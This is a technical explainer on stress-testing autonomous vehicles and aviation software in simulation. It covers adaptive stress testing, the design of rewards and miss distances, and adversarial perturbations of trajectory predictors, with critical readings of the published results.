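If one aircraft passes 150 feet directly above the other, the miss distance is 50, the larger of −500 and 50. If two aircraft are 510 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically, it is 10, the larger of 10 and −10. The second pair now correctly ranks as closer to failure.

But Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate robustness. Aircraft 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically score 2,500, and they would still score 2,500 at the same altitude, so the score can't guide a search toward bringing them together vertically. Dividing each margin by its own threshold reduces the imbalance, since the margins become 5 and 1 instead of 2,500 and 100, but the horizontal one still decides the score. If a requirement has no such natural scale, the tester needs to know the range of each variable,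 which may not be possible before the search.

### Where the signal misleads

An infinite TTC creates a flat region, where all runs score alike and the search has no direction to follow. There may be another around Apollo's failure at the stop sign, which arose only from a particular combination of events. A score based on how long the car stands still would be much the same for every run in which the car stops and then drives on, so it would do little to guide a search towards that combination. Someone who knew the code could reward the individual steps that lead to the failure, but a black-box tester doesn't know what they are.

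Using a single number for miss distance can also keep the search from finding a collision. Suppose two pedestrians cross the road, and the car's smallest gap is 1.0 metre to the first and 1.2 metres to the second. The score counts only the nearest pedestrian. If the car always stops 1 metre from the first, changing her movements won't lower the score. Reducing the second gap to 1.05 metres won't lower it either, even if a slightly larger change would have caused a collision. The search is then stuck in a local minimum, where no small change improves the score although a better score is possible elsewhere. Corso and colleagues describe a method that measures robustness separately for each variable and chooses which one to work on in each round.

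A search can improve its score without getting closer to a failure. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues looked for encounters in which ACAS X fails but the older collision avoidance system, TCAS, does not. Their reward subtracts the miss distance under ACAS X and adds the miss distance under TCAS. The search can therefore raise its score by bringing the aircraft closer together under ACAS X or by moving them farther apart under TCAS, but moving them apart under TCAS never produces a failure by itself. They kept the ten best-scoring runs from each of 2,700 searches, and only 28 of those 27,000 runs contained a near mid-air collision. Such encounters may simply be very rare, so the low count doesn't prove that the score was at fault. But a tester can't assume that a high-scoring run is a failure without checking for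 the failure event itself.

Moss and colleagues concluded that their arc-length miss distance was a "noisy measurement" of the actual distance to a failure. For about the first 500 of 5,000 runs, the average miss distance in their AST search stayed close to that of random sampling, which they attributed partly to the search's settings. Among runs without a failure, the two methods also had similar spreads of miss distances.

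Their averages suggest a reason. Random flight plans scored 407 on average, which corresponds to a discrepancy of about 2 inches, while the failure described above was an overshoot of 3 nautical miles. Many of the failures came from plans with two identical waypoints in a row, and others from plans with waypoints that nearly coincided. The discrepancy probably jumps when waypoints get that close, instead of growing steadily as the distance between them shrinks. If so, a plan with waypoints 1 mile apart may have the same 2-inch discrepancy as a plan with waypoints 20 miles apart, although it is much closer to failing. The spacing of the waypoints might have been a better guide, but a tester would be unlikely to think of it before seeing the failures.

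Results from another search method, the cross-entropy method, fit this explanation. It repeatedly adjusts its sampling to resemble the best-scoring runs so far. Moss and colleagues started it with waypoints an average of 1 nautical mile apart, rather than the 50 they used for random sampling, and it got stuck in a local minimum. Its average score was 626, which is farther from failure than random sampling's 407. Yet it found 24 failures in 5,000 runs, compared with 5 for random sampling.

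## How adaptive stress testing searches for failures

Miss distance gives one score for a whole run. But a run at the crosswalk can last 100 steps, so a search also has to work out which disturbances, at which steps, brought the car closer to the pedestrian. AST treats the search as a series of decisions. At each step, an adversary picks the disturbance, the simulator advances one step, and the adversary receives a reward. Reinforcement learning, which improves a program's decisions by trial and reward, trains the adversary to maximize its total reward.

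### The problem and the reward

Let $s_t$ be the state of the simulation at step $t$, $x_t$ the disturbance at that step and $E$ the set of failure states. Lee and colleagues look for the disturbances that solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{subject to } s_T\in E.$$

Adaptive stress testing is a form of most-likely-failure analysis that calculates the likelihood of a failure by multiplying the probabilities of the disturbances at each step. This assumes that each disturbance depends on earlier ones only through their effect on the state. A pedestrian who looks at her phone for three seconds doesn't fit this assumption unless the state includes her distraction.

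The standard reward has three cases:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is zero or a positive bonus, and $d$ is the miss distance.

Reinforcement learning adds rewards up, while the likelihoods of successive steps multiply. Logarithms convert one into the other. If three disturbances have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, which add up to −4.61, the logarithm of 0.01. A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the sequence with the highest sum of logarithms also has the highest product. (Lee and colleagues attribute this to the "convexity" of the logarithm. The logarithm is in fact concave, and the argument only needs it to be increasing.)

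The penalty for a run without a failure has to be large. Suppose a collision requires disturbances with a total log-likelihood of −150, while a run in which the pedestrian crosses normally and ends up 5 metres from the car has a total of −20. Without a large penalty, with $R_E=0$ and $d=5$, the collision scores −150 and the harmless run −25, so the search would return the harmless run. The 10,000-point penalty in the crosswalk experiment reverses that order. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* recommends such a constant so that even a very unlikely failure scores higher than every run without one, and a likelier failure scores higher than a less likely one.

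### Tree search with random seeds

Lee and colleagues received the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X as a compiled program with internal memory that they could neither read nor set, so they controlled the simulator by choosing the seeds for its random numbers. A seed is a number, or a list of numbers, that starts a pseudorandom number generator, and the same seed always produces the same disturbance. Choosing a seed for every step therefore fixes the whole run. Replaying the first ten seeds returns the simulator to its exact state after ten steps, so the list of seeds can be used in place of the hidden state.

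Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) arranges these lists as a tree. The root is the start of the run, each branch is a seed, and each node is the situation that the seeds leading to it produce. One iteration simulates one run:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the algorithm follows promising branches down the tree.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a situation that isn't in the tree yet, it adds a node.
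3. **Rollout.** From there it picks seeds at random until the run ends.
4. **Backpropagation.** It adds up the rewards and updates the average result of every branch it followed.

During selection, the algorithm takes the seed $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after choosing that seed, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the node and $N(s,x)$ counts how often the algorithm has tried the seed there. The constant $c$ sets how much it explores. Suppose a node has had 52 visits. One seed has an average of −400 after 50 tries, another has −450 after 2 tries, and $c$ is 100, as in the aircraft tests. The first scores −400 + 28 = −372 and the second −450 + 141 = −309, so the algorithm tries the second again. Its average is worse, but two tries are little evidence.

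The number of possible seeds is practically unlimited, so an algorithm that always tried new ones would never learn much about any of them. Progressive widening allows a new seed at a node only while the number already tried there is below $kN(s)^{\alpha}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node. With the values Lee and colleagues used, $k=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.85$, a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 177 after 1,000.

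Choosing seeds at random samples disturbances from the probability model, so each rollout is an ordinary random simulation from its starting node. The search begins much like random sampling and improves only as it returns to branches that have scored well.

A serious drawback of seeds is that the search can't use them to make small changes. Seeds 41 and 42 produce disturbances that are no more alike than those from any other two seeds, so when a pedestrian narrowly misses the car, the search can't adjust her acceleration slightly and has to draw a new seed. One seed also sets every disturbance in a step, so the search can't improve one pedestrian's movement without also changing the other pedestrian's movement and the sensor errors for both.

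The method still worked well on aircraft. Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, so 18% is not a failure rate for ACAS X. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe, since the search may have missed a failure.

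In 100 searches of encounters between three aircraft, adaptive stress testing found 25 near mid-air collisions. In some of them, ACAS X instructed all three aircraft to follow the same climb rate, because it coordinates aircraft in pairs and each had received conflicting messages. The developers already knew of this problem, which is good evidence that the search can find real design faults. Other results depended more on the model. In some two-aircraft encounters, one aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other just before they passed. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful.

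### Replacing the tree with a neural network

For the crosswalk, Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. The network receives each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. For each disturbance, it outputs the centre of a bell curve, from which the algorithm draws the actual value. After each batch of simulations, a training method called trust region policy optimisation adjusts the network to make high-reward disturbances more probable, while limiting how far the output can shift in one update.

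Unlike seeds, these outputs can change gradually. The network can make a pedestrian walk slightly faster, and what it learns in one position carries over to similar positions. But the simulator has to expose the positions and velocities, so it is no longer a black box, although the driving rule still is.

The tests used three arrangements of pedestrians, all walking at 1.4 m/s. In the first, a single pedestrian started 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane, and in the second, the distance was 4 metres. The third had one pedestrian at 2 metres and another approaching from the opposite side. Both methods found collisions in all three arrangements. Rewards closer to zero are better. Each simulator call advances the simulation by one step.

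| Arrangement | Tree search reward | Tree search reward without sensor noise | Network reward | Tree search calls, as reported | Network calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | −131 | −71 | −62 | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | −38 | −15 | −1.7 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 | 1,610 million | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues conclude that the network finds more likely failures than the tree search with less than 1% of the calls. That figure is wrong for the second arrangement, where the network's 0.8 million calls are 43% of the tree search's 1.85 million. The tree search counts are also inflated, because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average of 100 searches by 100 to represent the calls needed for confidence in the result. They describe no such multiplication for the network. A single tree search took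 an average of about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16.1 million calls in the three arrangements. Compared with a single search, the network used about a sixth as many calls in the first arrangement and a sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second, where the pedestrian hardly had to change her pace to be hit.

The rewards are a poor measure of likelihood too. In place of log-probability, Koren and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance $M$, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its expected value in standard deviations, extended to several variables at once. Each step costs $\log(1+M)$. Under their own bell-curve model, the log-likelihood falls by $M^2/2$. Compare a run that has one large disturbance with $M=9$ and a run that has ten small ones with $M=1$:

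| Disturbances | Cost in the crosswalk reward | Cost in log-likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|
| One with $M=9$ | 2.3 | 40.5 |
| Ten with $M=1$ | 6.9 | 5 |

The reward favours the single large disturbance, although the model makes it far less likely. It penalises small noise at every step especially heavily, and tree search can't remove that noise because each seed draws fresh noise. When Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search rewards without sensor noise, the network's lead in the first arrangement shrank from 69 points to 9. The lead remained large with two pedestrians, and they attribute the first pedestrian's awkward path to the shared seed.

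Both methods start from one fixed arrangement, so a tester has to repeat the search for every combination of starting position and speed. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) varied five starting conditions of the same crosswalk scenario. Testing just three values of each would require 243 separate searches, so they instead trained a single recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, on the whole range of starting conditions. The network receives the starting conditions and its own previous disturbance, so the simulator can again be a black box.

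From 32 test points, tree search found 21 collisions, the earlier type of network found 29, and the new network found 25. When Koren and Kochenderfer sampled the region around each point and kept the best result, the new network found a collision in all 32 regions, but this gave it more chances than the other methods had. Tree search had a better average reward than the earlier network (−193 against −230), but each average covers only the collisions that the method found. Tree search's average leaves out the 11 points where it found no collision, which were probably the harder ones.

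### The flight management experiment

The aviation trajectory predictor that Moss and colleagues tested takes a complete flight plan and returns a complete path, rather than reacting to disturbances step by step. They made the search sequential by letting AST add one waypoint at a time, choosing the wind there and the waypoint's direction and distance from the previous one. They ran the predictor only once the plan was complete, because each run took a lot of computation. The search used MCTS, but halfway through each rollout it reused the best seed found so far.

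Moss and colleagues tested AST, random sampling, the cross-entropy method, and sampling routes from a navigational database, which is where developers normally look for such failures. Each method had 5,000 runs on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

| Method | Failures | First failure | Average miss distance | Lowest miss distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AST | 4,394 | Run 61 | −923 | −1,148 |
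| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 | 626 | −1,077 |
| Random sampling | 5 | Run 128 | 407 | −1,128 |
| Database routes | 0 | None | 560 | 411 |

AST's 4,394 failures, a rate of 88%, do not show how many separate faults it found, because once the search finds a plan that fails, it keeps returning to that part of the tree. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures differ only slightly. A more meaningful advantage than the count is that only AST found failures in which two waypoints were almost, but not exactly, in the same place. All of these failures might still have a single cause in the software.

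AST has a smaller advantage in two other columns. Random sampling's worst failure had a discrepancy only about 18% smaller than that of AST's worst failure. AST also found its first failure earlier, which Moss and colleagues credit to the reuse of good seeds, but each method ran only one search. At random sampling's rate of 1 failure in 1,000 runs, there is a 6% chance of finding one within 61 runs, so luck can't be ruled out.

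The 5,000 samples of real routes from the database produced no failures, so testing only those routes would have missed the fault. This is the argument for searching beyond the database. But the result also suggests that the failing plans are probably unusual in service. Their importance depends on whether a pilot or another program could enter nearly the same waypoint twice.

Moss and colleagues also report that AST's failures were likelier. They define relative likelihood as a ratio of logarithms,

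$$\frac{\log p_{\text{method}}}{\log p_{\text{random}}},$$

and give 13.1 for AST and $4.5\times10^{-161}$ for the cross-entropy method. These values don't fit the definition. If random sampling's failures had an average log-likelihood of −100, AST's would have −1,310, making them far less likely, and those of the cross-entropy method would have almost exactly zero, making them nearly certain. Both values make sense as plain ratios of likelihoods, and that is probably what they are. AST's failures would then be 13 times as likely as those from random sampling. That is a modest difference for plans with 12 waypoints and four numbers per waypoint, and the comparison rests on only five random failures.

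### A reward that penalises marginal failures

For this experiment, Moss and colleagues changed the reward so that severity would count as well. A run now earns nothing until it ends, and then receives

$$R=\begin{cases}100\,(\log p-d) & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ \log p-d & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

They describe the factor of 100 as a bonus for failures. It is a bonus only if $\log p-d$ is positive. Otherwise it multiplies a penalty by 100. For three flight plans with $\log p=-100$:

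| Run | Discrepancy | $d$ | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 6 feet | 50 | −150 |
| Marginal failure | 16 feet | −50 | −5,000 |
| Severe failure | 3 nautical miles | −751 | +65,100 |

The marginal failure scores far worse than the harmless plan. At this likelihood, a failure has to exceed about 27 feet to outscore it, although the threshold for a failure is 10 feet. Less likely plans need an even larger failure. A search with this reward could therefore find a small failure and move away from it. This probably mattered little here, because the average miss distance of −923 shows that most failures were enormous. It could matter a great deal for a car, where a planner might first fail by a few centimetres. A large fixed bonus for every failure, added instead of multiplied, would solve the problem.

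The reward also means that the search can't be relied on to find the most likely failure. Doubling the discrepancy lowers the miss distance by 69 points, which offsets a drop of 69 in log-likelihood. The search will therefore accept a flight plan about $10^{30}$ times less likely if its discrepancy is twice as large.

### How other searches differ

AST competes with several other black-box methods, which differ mainly in how they choose the next run.

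| Method | How it chooses the next run | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Changes parts of earlier scenarios, often keeping those that score well | Starting scenarios and usually a score |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to earlier scores and picks a run that looks promising or uncertain | A score and preferably few parameters |
| Rapidly-exploring random trees | Picks a random target state and extends the nearest earlier run towards it | Access to the simulator's state and a distance between states |
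| AST | Learns from rewards which disturbance to choose at each step | A probability model and preferably a miss distance |

The search that tested Apollo is a form of fuzzing. Fuzzing is easy to start because it needs no probability model, but a tester has to judge separately whether a failing scenario is plausible.

Rapidly-exploring random trees come from path planning for robots. Like MCTS, they build a search tree, but they also need to measure the distance between states, which MCTS does not. Lee and colleagues point out that this distance is hard to define when the state mixes variables of different types and scales. In traffic, for instance, someone would have to define a distance between a red light and a green one. The method also has to operate directly on the state, so it could not have tested ACAS X.

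Moss and colleagues object that earlier work with Bayesian optimisation, simulated annealing and random trees does not give the likelihood of the failures it finds. This objection applies more to the scores those projects used than to the algorithms. Corso and colleagues describe a cost function that measures safety until a run fails and likelihood afterwards. Any optimiser can use this function if the tester has a probability model.

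AST differs from other methods mainly in using the order of events. Bayesian optimisation typically treats a whole run as one point, and a crosswalk run has 600 numbers, more than most versions of Bayesian optimisation handle well. But a tester can often describe the same situation with far fewer numbers. If only the pedestrian's starting time and walking speed vary, there are two numbers and no sequence to learn, so there is little reason to prefer AST. None of the aircraft, crosswalk and flight plan experiments compared AST with fuzzing or Bayesian optimisation, so they don't establish when AST is the better choice.

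Some recent work combines reinforcement learning with other search methods. *MARL-OT* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with several agents to guide fuzzing of a driving system. *Dynasto* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to control how the adversarial traffic behaves during a run, and an evolutionary search, which mutates and selects candidates, to choose the starting conditions. This division is sensible because the starting conditions are a short list of numbers, while behaviour is a long sequence.

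### When there is no probability model

AST needs a probability model, which is hard to build for traffic because drivers respond to one another. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a driving policy on a simulated three-lane highway, with AST controlling the eight nearest vehicles. At each step, every vehicle could change lanes left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. That gives $5^8=390{,}625$ combinations per step, and a realistic model would need a probability for each one in every traffic situation.

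Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced likelihood with danger in the search's reward. People labelled simulated situations as dangerous or not, and a neural network learned to predict those labels. The search received a reward for situations the network rated as dangerous. Where the network was unsure, the reward depended more on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

They checked the results against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe driving distances and responses. In one of two starting configurations, the median share of unsafe moments in a failing run rose from 21% with the distance-based reward to 32% with the learned one. These failures involved more prolonged danger, but they may still be unlikely, because the search no longer uses the part of AST that kept it away from very improbable cases.

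### AST on a commercial planner

The crosswalk car's driving rule was so simple that collisions were easy to find. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied AST to a harder case, a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The work had funding and co-authors from the trucking company Torc Robotics. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and the search adds errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

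Failures are much harder to find in the commercial planner than in the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula and the basis of the crosswalk rule. Under random sampling, the Intelligent Driver Model failed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner failed in none of 2,000.

Warner and colleagues compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling. That method starts with random error sequences and keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together. It then trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce similar sequences, and repeats the process with those.

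| Method | Evaluation runs | Collisions | Average log-likelihood of failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

AST clearly works on a planner that random sampling could not make fail, though the 300 runs leave out training and tuning. Both learning methods first trained for 1,000 runs. Warner and colleagues also tried 15 settings for AST with 300 runs each, another 4,500 in total. The tuning mattered, since a learning rate about three times too high cut the collision rate from 96% to 3%.

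AST is designed to find likely failures, but the diffusion method found much likelier ones. Part of the gap could come from the length of the runs, because the log-likelihood is summed only until the collision. But Warner and colleagues also observed mode collapse, in which a search settles on one pattern and keeps repeating it. AST's errors included an unnecessary shift to the right before the shift to the left that caused the collision. A larger penalty for runs without a failure can lead AST to more collisions but leave likelihood with almost no influence on the search. With a penalty of 500 points, 45% of runs ended in a collision, with an average log-likelihood of −2,465. With a penalty of 10,000 points, 96% did, but the average fell to −5,360.

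The error model complicates the comparison with random sampling. Its errors grow with distance (the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead), and Warner and colleagues treat it as an upper limit that a real sensor must meet. They argue that a sensor within the limit should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest. That is reasonable for the size of the errors, but the model also draws a new, independent error at every step. A misaligned sensor might place every vehicle 20 centimetres too far left for the whole run. Each of those errors is ordinary under the model, but to imitate them over 100 steps, random sampling would have to draw an error to the left every time, which has a probability of about 1 in $10^{30}$. AST can learn to push the errors in the same direction at every step, so it can find a collision that random sampling would almost never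 produce but that a misaligned sensor might cause routinely.

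## Testing the predictor alone with altered inputs

Warner and colleagues added errors to a truck's perception and looked for collisions, so every run needed a simulated highway. A tester who only wants to know how such errors affect the forecasts can instead take a recorded scene, alter part of the predictor's input and compare the new forecast with what happened next. This open-loop test can't show whether the wrong forecast would have changed the car's driving, but it takes far less computation, and neither the planner nor simulated traffic can cause a failure.

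### Shifting a road user's past

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe what they call the first attack of this kind. They imagine an adversary who drives near a self-driving car along a path designed to mislead its predictor. As a test, the attack works like this:

1. Take a recorded scene and pick one vehicle. In one of their datasets, its past consists of six positions, half a second apart.
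2. Shift these positions slightly, at random.
3. Check the shifted path against physical limits, and shrink the whole shift if it breaks any of them.
4. Run the predictor on the shifted past and measure how far its forecast is from the recorded future.
5. Adjust the shift to increase the error, and go back to step 3. After at most 100 rounds, keep the worst result.

A small shift can have a large effect because the predictor has to extrapolate. Suppose a car drives straight ahead, and the tester moves its last two positions 0.1 and 0.3 metres to the left. The car then seems to drift 0.2 metres sideways in the last half second, a speed of 0.4 m/s. A predictor that simply extended this motion would put the car 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.5 metres too far left after three seconds.

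Let $X$ be the vehicle's recorded past, $Y$ its recorded future, $\delta$ the shift, $f$ the predictor and $E$ the measure of error. The search then solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;E\bigl(f(X+\delta),\,Y\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_t\rVert\le 1\text{ m},\quad |q_t-\mu_q|\le 3\sigma_q .$$

Here $q$ stands in turn for speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate of change of each acceleration (jerk). Zhang and colleagues take the mean $\mu_q$ and standard deviation $\sigma_q$ of each quantity from the dataset. The 1-metre limit keeps the car in its lane, since a car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre to spare on each side. The error $E$ can be ADE, FDE or the average deviation in one direction. Testers can use the last of these to look specifically for false lane changes or false braking.

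These limits don't include curvature. At normal speeds the limit on sideways acceleration also keeps curvature realistic, because a car moving at speed $v$ along a path of curvature $\kappa$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa$. But at a walking pace of 1 m/s, a limit of 2 m/s² would allow a turn with a radius of half a metre, while a real car needs roughly 5 metres.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, alter the controls instead of the positions. They calculate the acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$ that would have produced the recorded path, change those within limits and recompute the path:

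$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+v_t\kappa_t\,\Delta t,$$

where $\theta$ is the heading. The new positions follow from speed and heading, so with sensible limits on $a$ and $\kappa$, a vehicle could drive every altered path. An earlier attack by Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, also used a model of vehicle dynamics, and it raised prediction errors by more than 50% on general metrics.

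For step 5, a tester with access to the network's internals can calculate how the error changes with each coordinate and adjust the shift accordingly. Without that access, Zhang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves ten candidate shifts towards the best ones found so far. The two methods did about equally well. The search covers only 12 numbers, two coordinates for each of six positions, compared with 600 for a run at the crosswalk. *DTP-Attack* (2026) describes a method that needs even less information, because it uses only yes-or-no results.

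### What the first attacks found

Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors on 100 scenes from each of three datasets. The attacks raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. In 62.2% of the attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, half a lane's width, which probably put the end of the forecast in a different lane.

Such percentages depend heavily on how accurate the predictor was to begin with, as the results for Apolloscape, a dataset of urban traffic, show:

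| Predictor | ADE with recorded past | ADE with altered past | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FQA | 2.37 m | 5.64 m | 138% |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 m | 7.14 m | 262% |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 m | 7.11 m | 443% |

Trajectron++ has by far the largest increase, but its error under attack, in metres, is level with that of GRIP++. FQA is the least accurate of the three on ordinary data but the most accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that it relies mainly on the last two positions, so shifting the others has little effect. Choosing the predictor with the lowest ADE on ordinary data would therefore have meant choosing one of the two that did worse under attack.

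The attack was weaker when a single altered path had to distort every forecast over three seconds. It raised ADE on Apolloscape by 142% instead of 239%, and the share of deviations above half a lane fell from 53.6% to 22%.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, left the shape of the vehicle's track alone and bent the road ahead of it. With $s_x$ as a map point's coordinate along the direction of travel and $s_y$ as its coordinate across it, they replace $s_y$ with

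$$s_y+f(s_x-b),$$

where $f$ is zero up to the border $b$, so the bend begins only where the forecast does. The function $f$ produces a single bend, two opposite bends or a road that swings from side to side. One of their example roads swings 12 metres to the side and back every 59 metres, and its tightest radius works out at about 14.6 metres.

The maximum speed at which a vehicle can take such a road is $v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu gR}$, where $R$ is the radius, $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which Bahari and colleagues set to 0.7. For the example road, the maximum is 10 m/s. If the vehicle's recorded speed is higher, they slow down its past track to that limit.

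On the original roads, the three predictors made forecasts that left the road in only 1% or 2% of scenes. On the bent roads, the share rose to 63% for WIMP, 66% for LaneGCN and 82% for DATF. A rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane stayed at 0%, which is good evidence that the bent roads were drivable. The three predictors' figures on the bent roads are worst cases, because the search tried many bends for each scene and kept the worst, and a scene counts as a failure if a single predicted point is off the road. Averaged over all scenes, 23% of LaneGCN's predicted points were off the road.

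Bahari and colleagues suspect that the predictors had learned to make little use of the map. In the training data, a vehicle's past path usually shows where it is going, so a network can do well by extending that path. This no longer works when the road ahead is altered to bend and the past path is left unchanged.

### Newer attacks and newer predictors

Schumann and colleagues object that earlier attacks can count a correct forecast as an error. Suppose a car turns left in the recording, but the altered past leaves it moving in a way that makes the turn impossible. A forecast that it will drive straight on is then correct, but it scores badly against the recorded turn. The objection applies less to the attack by Zhang and colleagues, who also checked speed, acceleration and jerk across the join between the altered past and the recorded future.

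Schumann and colleagues alter the other vehicle's future path as well as its past one, and keep both close to the original manoeuvre. They also search for a more dangerous kind of error, in which the other vehicle is on course to hit the self-driving car but the predictor forecasts no collision. Their attacks significantly increased prediction errors and collision rates for a state-of-the-art predictor.

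*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) presents a test platform that includes nine trajectory predictors, and reports that state-of-the-art models remain vulnerable both to targeted attacks and to data unlike their training data. *ControlledShifts* (2026) measures the second weakness in MTR, one of the predictors in that platform. In four tests with unfamiliar kinds of scenes, one of MTR's error scores rose by 0.04%, 7%, 9% and 21%. In the worst of the four tests, four of the five scores got worse by 21% to 26%, while the fifth improved by 39%. These changes are much smaller than those from attacks, as one would expect when nobody tunes each scene to mislead the predictor.

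*Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) removes some of the surrounding road users from the input to MTR and another predictor, EDA. It measures the average absolute change in minADE, so improvements count as much as deteriorations. If removing a parked car lowers the error by 0.5 metres in one scene and raises it by 0.5 metres in another, the average error doesn't change, but the average absolute change is 0.5 metres. The measure therefore shows how strongly forecasts depend on the other road users, but not whether removing them makes the forecasts worse.

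### Simulated rain

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) altered the lidar data used to produce the tracks, rather than shifting the tracks directly. They used AST to choose sequences of simulated rain, which removes some lidar points, shifts others and adds false reflections. The altered data then pass through a detector and a tracker to CoverNet, a predictor that chooses from a fixed set of candidate paths.

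A prediction counts as a failure when all five of CoverNet's most probable paths end more than 15 metres from where the vehicle actually ended up. This threshold, about four lane widths, excludes modest errors and captures forecasts of a quite different manoeuvre or speed. Vehicles whose forecasts were already that wrong without rain do not count.

Delecki and colleagues used 123 scenes recorded in clear weather. With simulated rain of 5 to 15 mm per hour, AST found prediction failures in 29.3% of the scenes, and random search found them in 21.9%. Each search had up to 2,000 iterations per scene to find one failure, so these percentages, like the Apollo figure, are not failure rates. The failures that AST found were also more likely under the rain model than those that random search found. Still, random search found failures in enough scenes to suggest that many of them are not especially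 rare under that model.

In one scene, the ego vehicle was waiting at a traffic light when the car to its left pulled away, going straight. Without rain, CoverNet predicted this correctly. With the rain AST chose, the detected outline of the car seemed to turn right, and CoverNet predicted that it would cut in front of the ego vehicle. A planner relying on that prediction might have braked hard unnecessarily.

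When Delecki and colleagues also counted tracking failures (a lost track, or a position off by more than 2 metres), AST found failures in 31.7% of scenes with the same rain and 51.2% with heavier rain. All were tracking failures, because the tracker failed before the forecast error grew large enough to count as a failure. A test of the whole perception system may therefore miss a predictor's weaknesses.

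### Missing maps, late detections and wrong headings

Some faults need no search at all. Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, simulated three problems that they had met when running predictors in a real vehicle. They removed the map, removed all but the latest observation of a road user, or turned the road user's last measured heading by 90 degrees. The table gives the minADE of two learned predictors on Waymo's public dataset:

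| Fault | MotionCNN | MultiPath++ |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.39 m | 1.34 m |
| No map | 2.93 m (+110.8%) | 2.30 m (+71.6%) |
| Only the latest observation | 3.96 m (+184.9%) | 2.49 m (+85.8%) |
| Heading wrong by 90 degrees | 18.74 m (+1,248.2%) | 20.70 m (+1,444.8%) |

The figure of 1,444.8% reflects how the software prepares the data more than what the network has learned about traffic. The software rotates the whole scene to line up with the road user's heading before making a forecast, so a heading error of 90 degrees turns the road and all the traffic sideways. The benchmark's simple straight-line predictor doesn't use the heading, so its error stayed at 8.83 metres, less than half that of either network.

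Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues chose 90 degrees as an extreme case, after seeing larger heading errors than they had expected in the vehicle. Delecki and colleagues found one way such an error could arise. In a smaller experiment on a single turning vehicle, losing just 15 lidar points in one time step flipped the vehicle's detected heading by almost 180 degrees, and CoverNet predicted that it would drive in the opposite direction.

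A significant number of forecasts became more accurate when the predictor ran without the map or the road user's history. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks have not learned the true relationships between the elements of a scene.

In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) found a predictor, Trajectron++, that handled missing data much better. They altered lidar data to slow the detector, because a real-time system drops frames it can't process in time. They then replaced each dropped frame in the predictor's input with the one before it. The resulting forecasts differed from those made with complete data by at most 0.24 metres on average over the path and 0.34 metres at its end. However, no more than two frames in a row were missing, so most of each vehicle's history was intact.

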